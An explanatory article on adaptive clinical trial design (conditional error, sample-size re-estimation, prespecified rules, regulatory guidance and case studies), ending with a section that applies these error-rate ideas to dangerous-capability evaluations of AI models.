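Each of the earlier methods also implies a conditional error for every interim result. The table compares these errors for a look at the halfway point. In the last column, the researchers use the ordinary test and choose the sample size most likely to give a false positive.

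| Interim z | Fisher's product | Original plan, or equal fixed weights | Ordinary test, worst choice of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 1.0 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.5 | 5.7% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| 2.0 | 17% | 22% | 100% |
| Average over all interim results | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

Fisher's product is the more lenient rule at z = 0 and the stricter one at z = 1.0. Researchers who could choose between the rules after the look would get the larger figure in each row, and the average of those figures would exceed 2.5%. Kunz and colleagues therefore insist that investigators decide before a look how to combine the data from before and after it. A protocol that specifies an ordinary final test on 200 patients per arm already fixes this choice, because the test gives the two halves of the data equal weight.

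### Redesigning the blood pressure trial

Suppose the researchers see z = 1.0 and decide that a benefit of 2 mmHg would still be worth having. With the 100 further patients per arm originally planned, a drug with that benefit would have only a 36% chance of success. For the 80% chance they want, the second-stage statistic Y must have a mean of 1.77 + 0.84 = 2.61, where 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. This requires 342 new patients per arm. The trial succeeds if Y is at least 1.77, which means a difference of about 1.35 mmHg among the new patients.

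The redesign requires many more patients if the early result is weaker. At z = 0 the conditional error is 0.3%, so Y for the new patients must exceed 2.77, and the same 80% chance of success requires 653 new patients per arm.

The researchers could also add a look halfway through the new stage. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary with a total one-sided error of 3.8% has cut-offs of 2.54 at that look and 1.80 at the end, which they would apply to the new patients alone. The final cut-off is slightly above the 1.77 they would use without the extra look, so adding the look reduces power somewhat. Kunz and colleagues expect unplanned interim analyses in general to reduce power.

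The researchers cannot declare success at an unplanned look. Even z = 3.0 gives a conditional error of only 59%, so they would still need some new patients and a second-stage p-value below 0.59. If they had planned a halfway look with O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs of 2.80 and 1.98, they could have stopped there, because 3.0 exceeds 2.80. At z = 1.0, that plan leaves a conditional error of 3.6%, slightly less than the 3.8% without a planned look, because it reserves some alpha for the halfway look.

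The principle extends to trials with several hypotheses if researchers apply it to every combination in the closed test. Suppose a trial compares two doses with placebo, and halfway through, z is 1.0 for the low dose and 1.5 for the high dose. The original plan tests the combined hypothesis, that neither dose works, with half of alpha for each dose. The conditional errors are 1.5% and 4.7%, or 6.2% in total. The test of the high dose alone uses full alpha and has a conditional error of 10.2%. If the researchers drop the low dose, they may use the whole 6.2% on the high dose when they test the combined hypothesis. The high dose must pass both tests, so it succeeds if its second-stage p-value is at most 0.062.

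*Graph Based, Adaptive, Multi Arm, Multiple Endpoint, Two Stage Design* (2025) applies this approach to the graphs that pass alpha between hypotheses. At the interim look, researchers can drop hypotheses, change the number of patients in each arm and redraw the graph, as long as the new test of each combination of hypotheses stays within the limit calculated for it from the first-stage data.

### What the original plan must supply

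Researchers can calculate the conditional error only if the original plan is specific enough. If the protocol had left the final size open, at either 200 or 250 patients per arm, the conditional error at z = 1.0 after 100 per arm would be 3.8% for a final size of 200 and 4.3% for 250. Choosing between them after seeing the data would inflate the type I error rate, which the method is meant to prevent.

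The formula above treats the standard deviation as known, but researchers must estimate it in a real trial, and the conditional error then depends on its true value. *Conditional Power and Friends* (2020) describes such nuisance parameters, which affect the calculation but are not of interest themselves, as a limitation of the principle. Statisticians can insert the current estimate, which makes the error control approximate. Alternatively, researchers can specify in advance how to combine the p-values from each stage, and then they don't need the old plan's conditional error.

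The null hypothesis must also stay the same. A conditional error calculated for blood pressure can't be used to test kidney function instead. The plan would have to include kidney function separately, for example as one of the hypotheses in a closed test. Investigators have more freedom to change the outcome before they see any comparative results. START:REACTS, a British trial of a balloon implant for torn shoulder tendons, had to replace its main outcome in 2020 because patients could not attend hospital for the shoulder assessment. The team switched to a questionnaire that patients could complete by post or phone. Kunz and colleagues report that the trial kept its integrity because the investigators made the change before anyone observed interim data.

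Patients who enrol after the change may differ from those who enrolled before it. If the drug doesn't work in either group, the error rate remains controlled. But if it works in only one group, the combined test can still reject the null hypothesis, and researchers learn little about whom the drug helps. They can test whether the effects differ between the two stages, but making the trial's success depend on that test can greatly reduce power even when the effects are the same.

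### When the ordinary test is safe

For some interim results, enlarging the trial makes a false positive less likely. Suppose the halfway result is z = 1.5 and the researchers add 342 patients per arm instead of the planned 100. If the drug is useless, the ordinary test will wrongly find an effect 7.8% of the time, compared with 10.2% under the original plan, because the extra patients dilute the strong result from the first half.

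Chen, DeMets and Lan turned this into a rule in 2004. The rule uses conditional power, the probability that the trial will end in rejection given the data so far and an assumed treatment effect. Researchers calculate it using the current estimate as the true effect. If they enlarge the trial only when conditional power is at least 50%, the ordinary test does not inflate the error rate. In the blood pressure trial, this requires a halfway z of at least 1.39. If the only possible change is to double the trial, a z of 1.20 is enough, or a conditional power of 36%. Mehta and Pocock used this result to build a design in which investigators add patients only when the interim result falls in a "promising zone".

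Rules that aim for a fixed conditional power can produce erratic sample sizes. Suppose the researchers use equal fixed weights and always aim for 80%, taking the current estimate as the true effect:

| Halfway z | Estimated benefit (mmHg) | Total patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.5 | 202 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 299 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 505 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 783 |

The estimates at this point have a standard error of 1.4 mmHg, so chance alone could easily produce the gap between the first and last rows, yet that gap nearly quadruples the size of the trial. In *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*, Jennison and Turnbull warn of pitfalls in the promising-zone approach, particularly when patients' responses take a long time to measure. They found that moderate increases over a wide range of interim results make better use of patients than large increases over a narrow one.

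### The efficiency objection

Some statisticians accept that these methods control the error rate but doubt that anyone should plan to use them. Tsiatis and Mehta (2003), in *On the inefficiency of the adaptive design for monitoring clinical trials*, proved that a standard group sequential test can improve on any design that adjusts its sample size to the observed effect. The group sequential test analyzes the data at the sample sizes where the adaptive trial might have ended. It bases each decision on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable all the data are under the two hypotheses. For normal outcomes with known variance, this ratio depends only on the overall difference and the total number of patients. The weighted statistic also depends on each patient's stage, which adds noise but no information about the drug.

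In the redesigned blood pressure trial, the two stages have 100 and 342 patients per arm but are weighted equally. On average, the weighted statistic is as informative as an ordinary test on 406 patients per arm, so the trial loses the equivalent of about 36 of its 442 patients per arm. The software manual chapter *Two-stage design with sample size re-estimation* similarly concludes that it is easy to derive a very inefficient design from conditional power, and that a group sequential design is often the better choice.

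Mehta later defended sample size re-estimation in a paper with Liu. *Adaptive SSR*, a summary from Cytel, the trial-design software company that Mehta co-founded, concedes that an adaptive design may lose a little power when viewed from the planning stage. The defence is financial, because a group sequential design requires the sponsor to commit to a large maximum sample at the outset, while an adaptive one lets the sponsor start small and invest more if the interim results are promising. This helps a company that cannot raise the whole sum beforehand, but it does not refute the proof. A sponsor who can afford the larger commitment has little reason to prefer the adaptive design.

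The objection carries less weight against unplanned changes, because a trial already under way cannot go back and adopt the better group sequential design. *Conditional Power and Friends* considers investigators who realise midway that their single-stage design was a poor choice. They can switch to a design close to the best two-stage one, but must stay within the conditional error of the old plan. They therefore recover only part of the efficiency they would have gained by starting with the better design.

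### The objection to unequal weights

Burman and Sonesson questioned in a 2006 paper whether flexible designs are sound, arguing that patients who contribute the same information should count equally. In the redesigned trial, each early patient has 1.85 times the weight of a later one, only because of when they enrolled. If researchers instead cut the second stage to two patients per arm after the first 100, each later patient has seven times the weight of an earlier one, and the weighted test could declare the drug effective even though patients on placebo did better overall.

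One reply is that researchers can express the same test with equal weights for all patients, by computing the ordinary z statistic from all 442 patients per arm and adjusting the cut-off. For the interim result of 1.0, requiring Y > 1.77 is the same as requiring a pooled z above 2.03. The cut-off is stricter because the researchers chose the sample size after an interim look at the data.

This answers the complaint about votes but not the deeper one about evidence, because the cut-off depends on the order in which the results arrived. With the same 342 new patients per arm, the cut-off would be 2.44 after an interim z of 0 and 1.83 after an interim z of 1.5. Two trials with identical totals and a pooled z of 2.2 could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Anscombe's objection to sequential analysis applies here too, and more strongly than to an ordinary group sequential design, whose cut-offs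 depend on the number and timing of the looks but not on the earlier results.

Researchers can rule out the most awkward results by also requiring the ordinary pooled test to pass. The error rate cannot rise, because the second requirement only removes rejections. In the example, the cut-off after an interim z of 1.5 rises from 1.83 back to 1.96, and no trial can succeed when its patients did better on placebo overall. The trial loses some power after strong interim results. A minimum size for the second stage also helps, because it prevents a few late patients from deciding the trial.

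## Why adaptation rules are fixed before results are seen

The conditional error principle lets researchers redesign a trial for any reason, even one that nobody foresaw. They still need a definite plan to start from, and regulators also expect sponsors to write into the protocol when the looks will happen, what may change and on what grounds. One argument for fixing these rules in advance concerns the meaning of an error rate. Another is that people who have seen the results can pick the rule that suits them. A third is that knowing the results changes how people run the trial.

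### An error rate depends on what the analysts would have done

Suppose two teams run the blood pressure trial with 200 patients per arm and get identical data, with z = 1.2 halfway and z = 2.1 at the end. The first team planned a single test at the end. The second also planned to test halfway, and to stop and announce a finding if z was outside ±1.96. Both teams continue to the end and report p = 0.036, but the false positive rate is 5% for the first team's procedure and 8.3% for the second's. The difference comes entirely from outcomes that did not occur, in which the halfway result was strong enough for the second team to stop.

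A third team looks at its results halfway through with no rule and continues because the result seems unclear. Its error rate depends on which results would have led it to stop. If it would have stopped only for a z beyond ±3, the rate is about 5.1%. If a z beyond ±1.96 would have been enough, the rate is 8.3%, and it could be higher still if a disappointing result would have led the team to add patients. The team never had to decide what it would do at z = 2.3, for example, so its error rate is undefined, and asking its members afterwards doesn't help much, even if they are entirely honest.

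Statisticians also need a fixed rule when they estimate an error rate by simulation, because their program must specify what happens after every possible interim result. The FDA's E20 draft suggests that sponsors may need 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario to estimate the Type I error rate. If the true rate is 2.5%, 100,000 trials give a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Even an estimate this precise doesn't apply to the real trial if the committee follows a different rule from the simulated one.

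### Choosing the rule for its answer

People who have seen the results can choose a rule that makes the study count as a success. Readers of the published report usually can't tell that this happened, because the chosen analysis may be reasonable, unless they can compare it with a protocol dated before the results were seen.

CAPRICORN shows how uncomfortable it can be to keep to a plan. The trial compared the beta-blocker carvedilol with a placebo in 1,959 patients whose hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack. Its primary endpoint was death from any cause. Partway through, fewer patients had died overall than the investigators expected, which threatened the trial's power. The steering committee, which did not know how the two arms compared, added a second primary endpoint, death or hospital admission for cardiovascular problems. It gave 0.045 of the two-sided alpha to the new endpoint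 and left 0.005 for deaths alone. Dargie reported the results for the investigators in *The Lancet* in 2001:

| Endpoint | Carvedilol | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | p-value | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiovascular admission | 340 (35%) | 367 (37%) | 0.92 (0.80–1.07) | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Death from any cause | 116 (12%) | 151 (15%) | 0.77 (0.60–0.98) | 0.03 | 0.005 |

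Patients on carvedilol had a 23% lower death rate, but the trial formally failed on both endpoints. The p-value for deaths was 0.03, which would have met the original plan's threshold of 0.05. Investigators who may use whichever plan succeeds are in effect testing deaths at 0.05 and the composite at 0.045. With an ineffective drug, they would have a 9.3% chance of at least one false positive if the endpoints were independent, and somewhat less here because deaths count towards both. If alpha had been split equally, at 0.025 for each endpoint, the mortality result would still have narrowly missed significance.

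A more lenient reading is also sensible, because the committee changed the endpoint without seeing the comparison, deaths had been the original endpoint, and other trials had already found that beta-blockers save lives in heart failure. The FDA approved carvedilol for these patients in 2003. Regulators can openly weigh outside evidence of this kind as a judgement about the drug, as long as they acknowledge that the trial failed its test.

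### Why interim results stay confidential

If a trial's early results leak, doctors may stop referring patients or refer different ones. Participants who hear that the drug looks weak may stop taking it or drop out. The people assessing outcomes may start to see what they expect. According to the FDA draft, such effects are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". Statisticians can calculate how extra looks affect z and correct for them with a stricter cut-off, but they have no comparable calculation for a change in who enrols.

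The LIGHT trial tested whether a weight-loss pill combining naltrexone and bupropion was safe for the heart. In 2015 its sponsor, Orexigen, released an analysis of the first quarter of the planned events, which gave a hazard ratio of 0.59 in the drug's favour. After half of the planned events, the ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval that included both substantial benefit and substantial harm. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it after the disclosure, as Nissen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016, and it remained uncertain whether the pill was safe for the heart.

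To prevent this, the FDA draft limits unblinded results to two groups. Independent statisticians, ideally from outside the sponsor and with no other role in the trial, prepare the interim reports. The data monitoring committee reads them and sends a recommendation to designated sponsor staff who are separate from the trial team. In general, those staff should be able to act on a recommendation to continue, or a recommendation to adopt a particular sample size, without seeing any results. If the committee recommends stopping, it may show them the main efficacy and safety figures so that they can decide. A sponsor who wants wider access needs a compelling reason and must keep a record of who saw what.

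Confidentiality matters even when everyone knows which treatment each patient receives, as in a trial comparing surgery with tablets. A doctor in such a trial knows how a few patients are doing but doesn't need to know how the two arms compare overall.

A change to the trial can reveal the interim result. For example, the rule described earlier always resizes the blood pressure trial for 80% conditional power, so anyone who knows the rule and hears that the new total is 299 patients per arm can work backwards to z = 1.5 and an estimated benefit of 2.1 mmHg. The sponsor can prevent this by allowing only a few possible sizes, so that a wide range of results leads to the same size. It can also keep the formula in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, or tell hospitals only that recruitment has not reached its target.

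Any of these measures can fail, so regulators also compare the results and the types of patients before and after each interim analysis. A marked difference may be due to chance, a change in medical care or leaked information, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the data alone.

### Rules to obey and rules to announce

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together drug regulators and industry to agree on common standards. Its E20 draft requires sponsors to describe in advance the rule that will guide each adaptation. Whether the committee must then follow the rule depends on the statistical method.

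Suppose a trial will drop the less effective of two doses halfway through. At the interim look, both doses work about equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A committee bound to the efficacy rule might have to keep the more dangerous dose. The FDA draft therefore generally recommends methods that remain valid when the committee departs from the announced rule, such as a final test that combines the stages with fixed weights. The trial must then use those weights, but the committee may depart from the selection rule. Announcing the rule is still useful because the sponsor needs it to calculate power and the committee needs to agree to it before the trial starts.

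Some designs control the error rate only if the adaptation rule is followed exactly. For example, when a survival trial is resized, using interim results that help predict later deaths can raise the error rate, even with a fixed-weight test. One remedy in the draft is a rule that depends only on the primary endpoint and allows no exceptions. When the error rate depends on following the rule, the protocol should make that clear.

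The distinction is easiest to quantify for futility rules, many of which rely on conditional power. For a final cut-off c, a look at information fraction t and an assumed true effect θ,

conditional power = 1 − Φ((c − √t × z₁)/√(1 − t) − θ√(I₂ − I₁))

where I₁ and I₂ are the information at the look and at the end. With θ = 0, this is the conditional error. The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect. In the blood pressure trial with 200 patients per arm, a halfway z of 1.0 gives a conditional power of 64% if the drug lowers blood pressure by the planned 3 mmHg. If the true benefit equals the current estimate of 1.4 mmHg, conditional power is only 22%. A rule that stops below 30%, say, is therefore incomplete until researchers specify the effect they will assume.

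Suppose the researchers plan to stop for futility whenever the halfway z is below 1.0. Some useless drugs with a weak first half would have passed the final test by luck, and stopping early removes those false positives. With a **binding** rule, the researchers assume the committee will always stop when the rule says to, so they lower the final cut-off to bring the error rate back up to 2.5%. With a **non-binding** rule, they leave the cut-off at 1.96 and accept a lower error rate when the committee follows the rule.

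| Futility rule | Final cut-off | Error if obeyed | Error if ignored | Power for 3 mmHg if obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 1.85 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 81% |
| Non-binding | 1.96 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 79% |

If a committee ignores the binding rule, every trial continues to a final test at 1.85, and 3.2% of useless drugs pass. The lower cut-off is valid only if trials stop early when the rule requires it. The non-binding version keeps the false-positive rate within its planned limit whatever the committee does, but here it reduces power by about two percentage points.

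That small drawback is worth accepting because committees often have good reasons to continue. A drug with a weak primary result may look unusually safe, or a secondary outcome may be improving. The FDA draft generally recommends non-binding futility rules for this reason.

### The aducanumab trials

Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each comparing a low and a high dose with a placebo. The main outcome was the score on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning after 78 weeks. The plan allowed the company to stop the trials if conditional power fell below 20%. Conditional power was below 20% in an interim analysis of data up to December 2018, and in March 2019 Biogen announced that it was ending both trials.

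By then the trials had collected about three more months of data. Biogen analysed the larger dataset, and in October 2019 it announced that it would seek approval after all. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, they declined 0.03 points more (p = 0.83).

The futility calculation had assumed that the drug's future effect in each trial would match the average across both. This was reasonable for trials of identical design, but their results were already diverging. Calculated from its own data, conditional power for high-dose EMERGE would have been well above 20%. Reversing the decision did not in itself inflate the error rate, because nobody had relaxed the efficacy test in return for the futility rule. The final analysis also used only data from before the March announcement, so news of the stop could not have influenced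 them.

The harder problem was interpreting one success and one failure. Biogen argued that more patients in EMERGE had received the full high dose, after a protocol change partway through raised the dose for carriers of a gene linked to Alzheimer's. That may be true, but the company settled on this explanation after seeing which trial had worked. If a drug has no effect, the chance that the better of two trials favours it at least as strongly as EMERGE did is about 1.2%, twice EMERGE's one-sided p-value of 0.006. Combining the two trials with equal weight gives z = 1.63, a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

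In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency nevertheless granted accelerated approval in June 2021, based on the drug's removal of amyloid plaques from the brain rather than its effect on patients' functioning. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would discontinue the drug. A third trial, with the dose fixed from the start, could have tested the company's explanation properly.

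### Unplanned changes and the state of the guideline

The FDA draft covers only planned changes, so it excludes protocol amendments that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results, as well as changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. It would therefore exclude CAPRICORN's new endpoint and most uses of the conditional error principle to rescue a trial already under way. The draft doesn't prohibit such changes, but a sponsor making one can't cite it for support and has to persuade regulators case by case that the calculations are correct and the data were kept confidential.

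Companies have objected to a different part of the draft, which asks sponsors to give "a clear and compelling justification" for an adaptive design and to compare it with alternatives, including non-adaptive ones. Drug companies and European industry groups broadly welcomed the guideline but replied that this requirement seems to demand more effort than a conventional design does (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* includes requests for more examples and for explicit recognition of platform trials, which test several treatments under one continuing protocol.

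The complaint about justification is partly fair, since a badly chosen fixed sample size can waste as many patients as a badly chosen adaptation. But the draft accepts that a carefully planned interim look with suitable stopping rules may add very little uncertainty, and most of its cautions are about trials that change several features at once.

The E20 draft still appears to be the current text. ICH endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA labels its version "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists only one final guideline from the June 2026 assembly, on good clinical practice. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that after the next assembly, scheduled for 17 and 18 November, ICH announced it had adopted a guideline on stability testing. Neither report mentions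 E20.

### Do stopping rules affect the evidence?

The likelihood principle formalizes Anscombe's complaint that a conclusion should not depend on what researchers might have observed. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown quantity. Under the principle, two experiments with proportional likelihoods give the same evidence about that quantity. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that the principle follows from two assumptions that many statisticians already accepted.

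Suppose twelve patients try two headache tablets and nine prefer the new one. If the researchers had planned to ask exactly twelve patients, the one-sided p-value is the chance that nine or more would prefer the new tablet if patients chose at random, which is 7.3%. If they had planned to continue until three patients preferred the old tablet, the p-value is the chance of needing twelve or more patients, again if patients chose at random, which is 3.3%. If q is the true share of patients who prefer the new tablet, the likelihood is 220q⁹(1 − q)³ under the first plan and 55q⁹(1 − q)³ under the second. These are proportional, so by the likelihood principle the evidence is the same under both plans, even though only the second gives a p-value below 5%.

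Frequentists reply that if a method ignores the stopping rule, a researcher can make it reach a chosen conclusion. Armitage pressed this point against the Bayesian Leonard Savage in a discussion published in 1962. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible effect as equally plausible. The updated probability that the drug works is Φ(z), which exceeds 97.5% exactly when z exceeds 1.96. A researcher who can recruit forever is certain to cross that threshold at some point, even with a useless drug. Bayesians answer that nobody believes a flat prior, since it treats an effect of 300 mmHg as being as plausible as one of 3 mmHg. A realistic prior pulls early results towards zero and makes misleading ones rarer, though how much rarer depends on the prior.

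The frequentist reply is the stronger one for drug approval, where regulators need a known error rate. It is less convincing for a doctor learning from one completed trial, who may reasonably care more about the twelve patients' results than the researchers' plans.

The dispute concerns only the first argument for fixed rules, about defining an error rate. A Bayesian who chooses the prior after seeing the data can reach almost any conclusion, and a leaked Bayesian analysis changes doctors' behaviour just as a leaked p-value does. The FDA draft therefore applies the same principles of planning and confidentiality to both kinds of trial.

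### Bayesian trials and the regulators

In the simplest use of Bayesian methods, a committee might stop a trial for futility when the predicted chance of success is low, while the final analysis remains an ordinary test at the 2.5% level. If the futility rule is non-binding, it cannot raise the type I error rate. The E20 draft sets the same expectations for such a trial as for any other adaptive design.

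Regulators are more cautious when the prior includes results from earlier studies. Suppose an earlier trial of the blood pressure drug found a benefit of 2 mmHg with a standard error of 1 mmHg, and the new trial has 200 patients per arm, which gives the same standard error. The updated estimate is the average of the two results, with a standard deviation of 0.71 mmHg. If success requires a 97.5% probability of benefit, the average must exceed 1.39 mmHg, so the new trial needs to show a benefit of only 0.77 mmHg. A drug with no effect would reach that threshold in 22% of trials.

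A Bayesian would say that this figure ignores the earlier evidence, and that this evidence makes it unlikely the drug is useless. But if the earlier trial enrolled a different kind of patient, or if the sponsor picked it from several because its result was favourable, relying on it carries that error into the new trial's analysis. The FDA draft therefore asks sponsors to list all the potentially relevant sources, explain why they left any out, and analyse the new data without the borrowed information as well. ICH's members have not fully agreed on this section of the draft, and a footnote invites comments on when Bayesian methods are appropriate.

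In January 2026, the FDA went further with its own draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products. Sponsors can still set the required probability of benefit so that the Type I error rate stays below a chosen limit, as Pfizer and BioNTech did. The guidance also describes success criteria based directly on the updated probability, which makes the justification of the prior central to the agency's review. Under either approach, the sponsor must specify the prior and the success criterion before the trial begins.

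## What error rates, looks and changes mean in AI evaluation

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They may check, for example, whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. The tasks, scoring rules and test software together form an evaluation suite. As in a trial, the results depend partly on chance and lead to a decision, and the people running the tests sometimes change course after seeing them. The main terms translate as follows:

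| Clinical trial | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis: the drug has no effect | The model is at or above the danger threshold |
| Type I error: declaring a useless drug effective | False clearance |
| Type II error: missing a drug that works | False alarm |
| Information: patients or events | Independent tasks |
| Look: an interim analysis | A result from a new checkpoint, a rerun or a rescoring |
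| Adaptation: a new sample size, dose or endpoint | Adding, dropping or correcting tests |

### False clearance and false alarm

A cautious safety decision starts from the assumption that the model is dangerous, just as a trial starts from the assumption that the drug is useless. Suppose a developer will add strict safeguards to any model that succeeds at 5% or more of a class of hacking tasks. The null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at least 5%. The type I error is a false clearance, which means concluding that the rate is below 5% when it isn't. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, which means treating a model below the threshold as dangerous.

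Evaluators could instead assume that the model is safe and look for significant evidence of danger. Alpha would then limit false alarms, and a weak test would favour release. With only ten tasks, a model whose true success rate is 5% fails them all 60% of the time. An evaluator who assumes safety would then find no significant evidence of danger, while one who assumes danger couldn't clear the model, because a dangerous model would so often produce the same result.

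Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a cautious decision. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons, so it treated the model as if it could and applied the corresponding safeguards.

A clean record proves less than it seems to. If a model's true success rate is p, it fails n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100 this is 4.8%. A test that allows a 5% chance of false clearance can therefore only just rule out a rate of 3%. In general, the highest rate still compatible with no successes at that level is

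1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tasks, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3% success rate matters if people can keep trying, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

With a threshold of 5%, 59 tasks without a success are just enough for clearance. But that rule also stops many models that are well below the threshold. Allowing a few successes in a longer test keeps the same protection and causes fewer false alarms:

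| Tasks | Successes allowed | False clearance if the true rate is 5% | False alarm if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 4% |

The evaluators must choose a row before they see the results. If they plan on 59 tasks, see one success and then extend the test to 93, a model at the threshold has two chances to pass, and its probability of false clearance rises to 7.5%.

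### Independent tasks as information

These figures assume that every task is a separate piece of evidence. Tasks in a real suite often come in families, such as ten variations on one kind of software flaw, and a model that can solve one will probably solve others. If each family has m tasks and any two tasks in it have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tasks. Since information is the reciprocal of the variance, n tasks are worth

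n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 400 tasks in 40 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within families, this is 400/3.7, or about 108. A model that fails all 400 could, by this approximation, still have a success rate of 2.7%, whereas 400 independent failures would put the limit at 0.7%.

Making the families bigger helps little. With 20 tasks in each family, the suite's 800 tasks are worth 119 independent tasks, and no family size can raise that number above 133. Adding 40 new families of ten tasks instead would raise it to 216.

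The order of the tasks also affects the information fraction. If the evaluators have run 20 complete families, they have half the tasks and half the information. If they have instead run the first five tasks in all 40 families, they still have half the tasks, but these carry as much information as 91 independent tasks, which is 84% of the information they will have at the end. A spending function should use the fraction of information rather than the fraction of tasks run.

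METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to a summary of its post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and each model usually attempts each task eight times, for a total of about 1,840 attempts. But if the families were equal in size and the correlation within them were again 0.3, the tasks would give only as much information as about 147 independent ones. METR accounts for this by resampling families, tasks and attempts when it calculates its confidence intervals.

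Repeated attempts at the same tasks mostly measure how a model does on those particular tasks. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 700 times on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, and the model succeeded 52.6% of the time. If the 700 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points. Anthropic puts it between 3.5 and 4.5 for each model it tested, so the 700 attempts provide no more information than about 200 independent ones. A given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so more attempts at those tasks would add little information.

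Evaluators must also define success. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 simple prompts in families of four. The five best models succeeded at least once in every family, but on average they succeeded consistently in only 86% of families. Consistent success matters to a customer who needs reliable work. For a dangerous ability, success at least once may be the more relevant measure, because an attacker often needs to succeed only once.

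### What counts as a look

Any result counts as a look if the evaluators would have cleared the model had the score been good enough, even if they called the run preliminary.

Some looks test a new checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Each checkpoint differs from the one before it, as a reformulated drug differs from the original, so their results can't simply be pooled. Suppose a developer tests five equally dangerous checkpoints, each with a 5% chance of false clearance, and releases any that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 23% if the results are independent, and lower if the checkpoints resemble each other and face the same tasks.

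Anthropic tests several checkpoints but bases its final decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it, so it can't just pick a checkpoint that scored well by chance. Some of the evidence still comes from earlier versions. For Mythos 5.1, most of the biology experts worked with an earlier checkpoint from which Anthropic had removed the usual refusals. Anthropic considered that version representative but more prone to certain weaknesses, which modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment. Outside testers have the same problem. METR (2026) published its summary about the later Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but based it on observations from 23 September of an early checkpoint.

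Reruns are another kind of look. Evaluators may repeat a test because the software crashed, or because they think better instructions would bring out more of the model's ability. If they run the 59-task test three times and clear the model when any run has no successes, a model with a 5% chance of success at every task has a 14% chance of being cleared. If the model always solves the same three tasks and never the others, the reruns change nothing. The safe course is to decide beforehand which run counts, or to count a success in any run against the model.

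Rescoring is easy to overlook because it needs no new attempts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Rescoring therefore matters more for decisions based on one model's score than for those based on the trend.

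After Anthropic updated its test software, two models switched order on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5's went from 0.56 to 0.59. Both stayed far above the experts' average of 0.221, but a change of this size could matter when a score is close to a threshold. On one of two longer virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, so a drop of 0.02 would have put it below the threshold.

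### Adding and dropping tests

Whether extra tests make false clearance more likely depends on the decision rule. Under the all-must-pass rule, a developer clears a model only if it stays below the danger threshold on every test. If each test has at most a 5% chance of false clearance, so does the overall decision. Adding another test can turn a clearance into a refusal but never the reverse, so it cannot raise the chance of false clearance.

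Dropping a test can raise the chance of clearing a dangerous model. If a model is dangerous only at hacking and the developer drops the hacking test, the 5% limit on false clearance no longer applies, because no remaining test would catch the danger. Letting the evaluators choose which test to drop after seeing the results is also risky. Suppose two independent tests measure the same ability and each has a 5% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that the model passes both is 0.25%. If the evaluators can find a reason to discard whichever test the model fails, it needs to pass only one, and the chance of clearing it rises to 9.75%.

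Adding tests increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, and any failure raises an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The developer could reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% per test, which keeps the total below 5%. But if it does so by making each test more lenient, false clearance becomes more likely. Lowering both error rates requires more information, which the larger tests in the earlier table provide.

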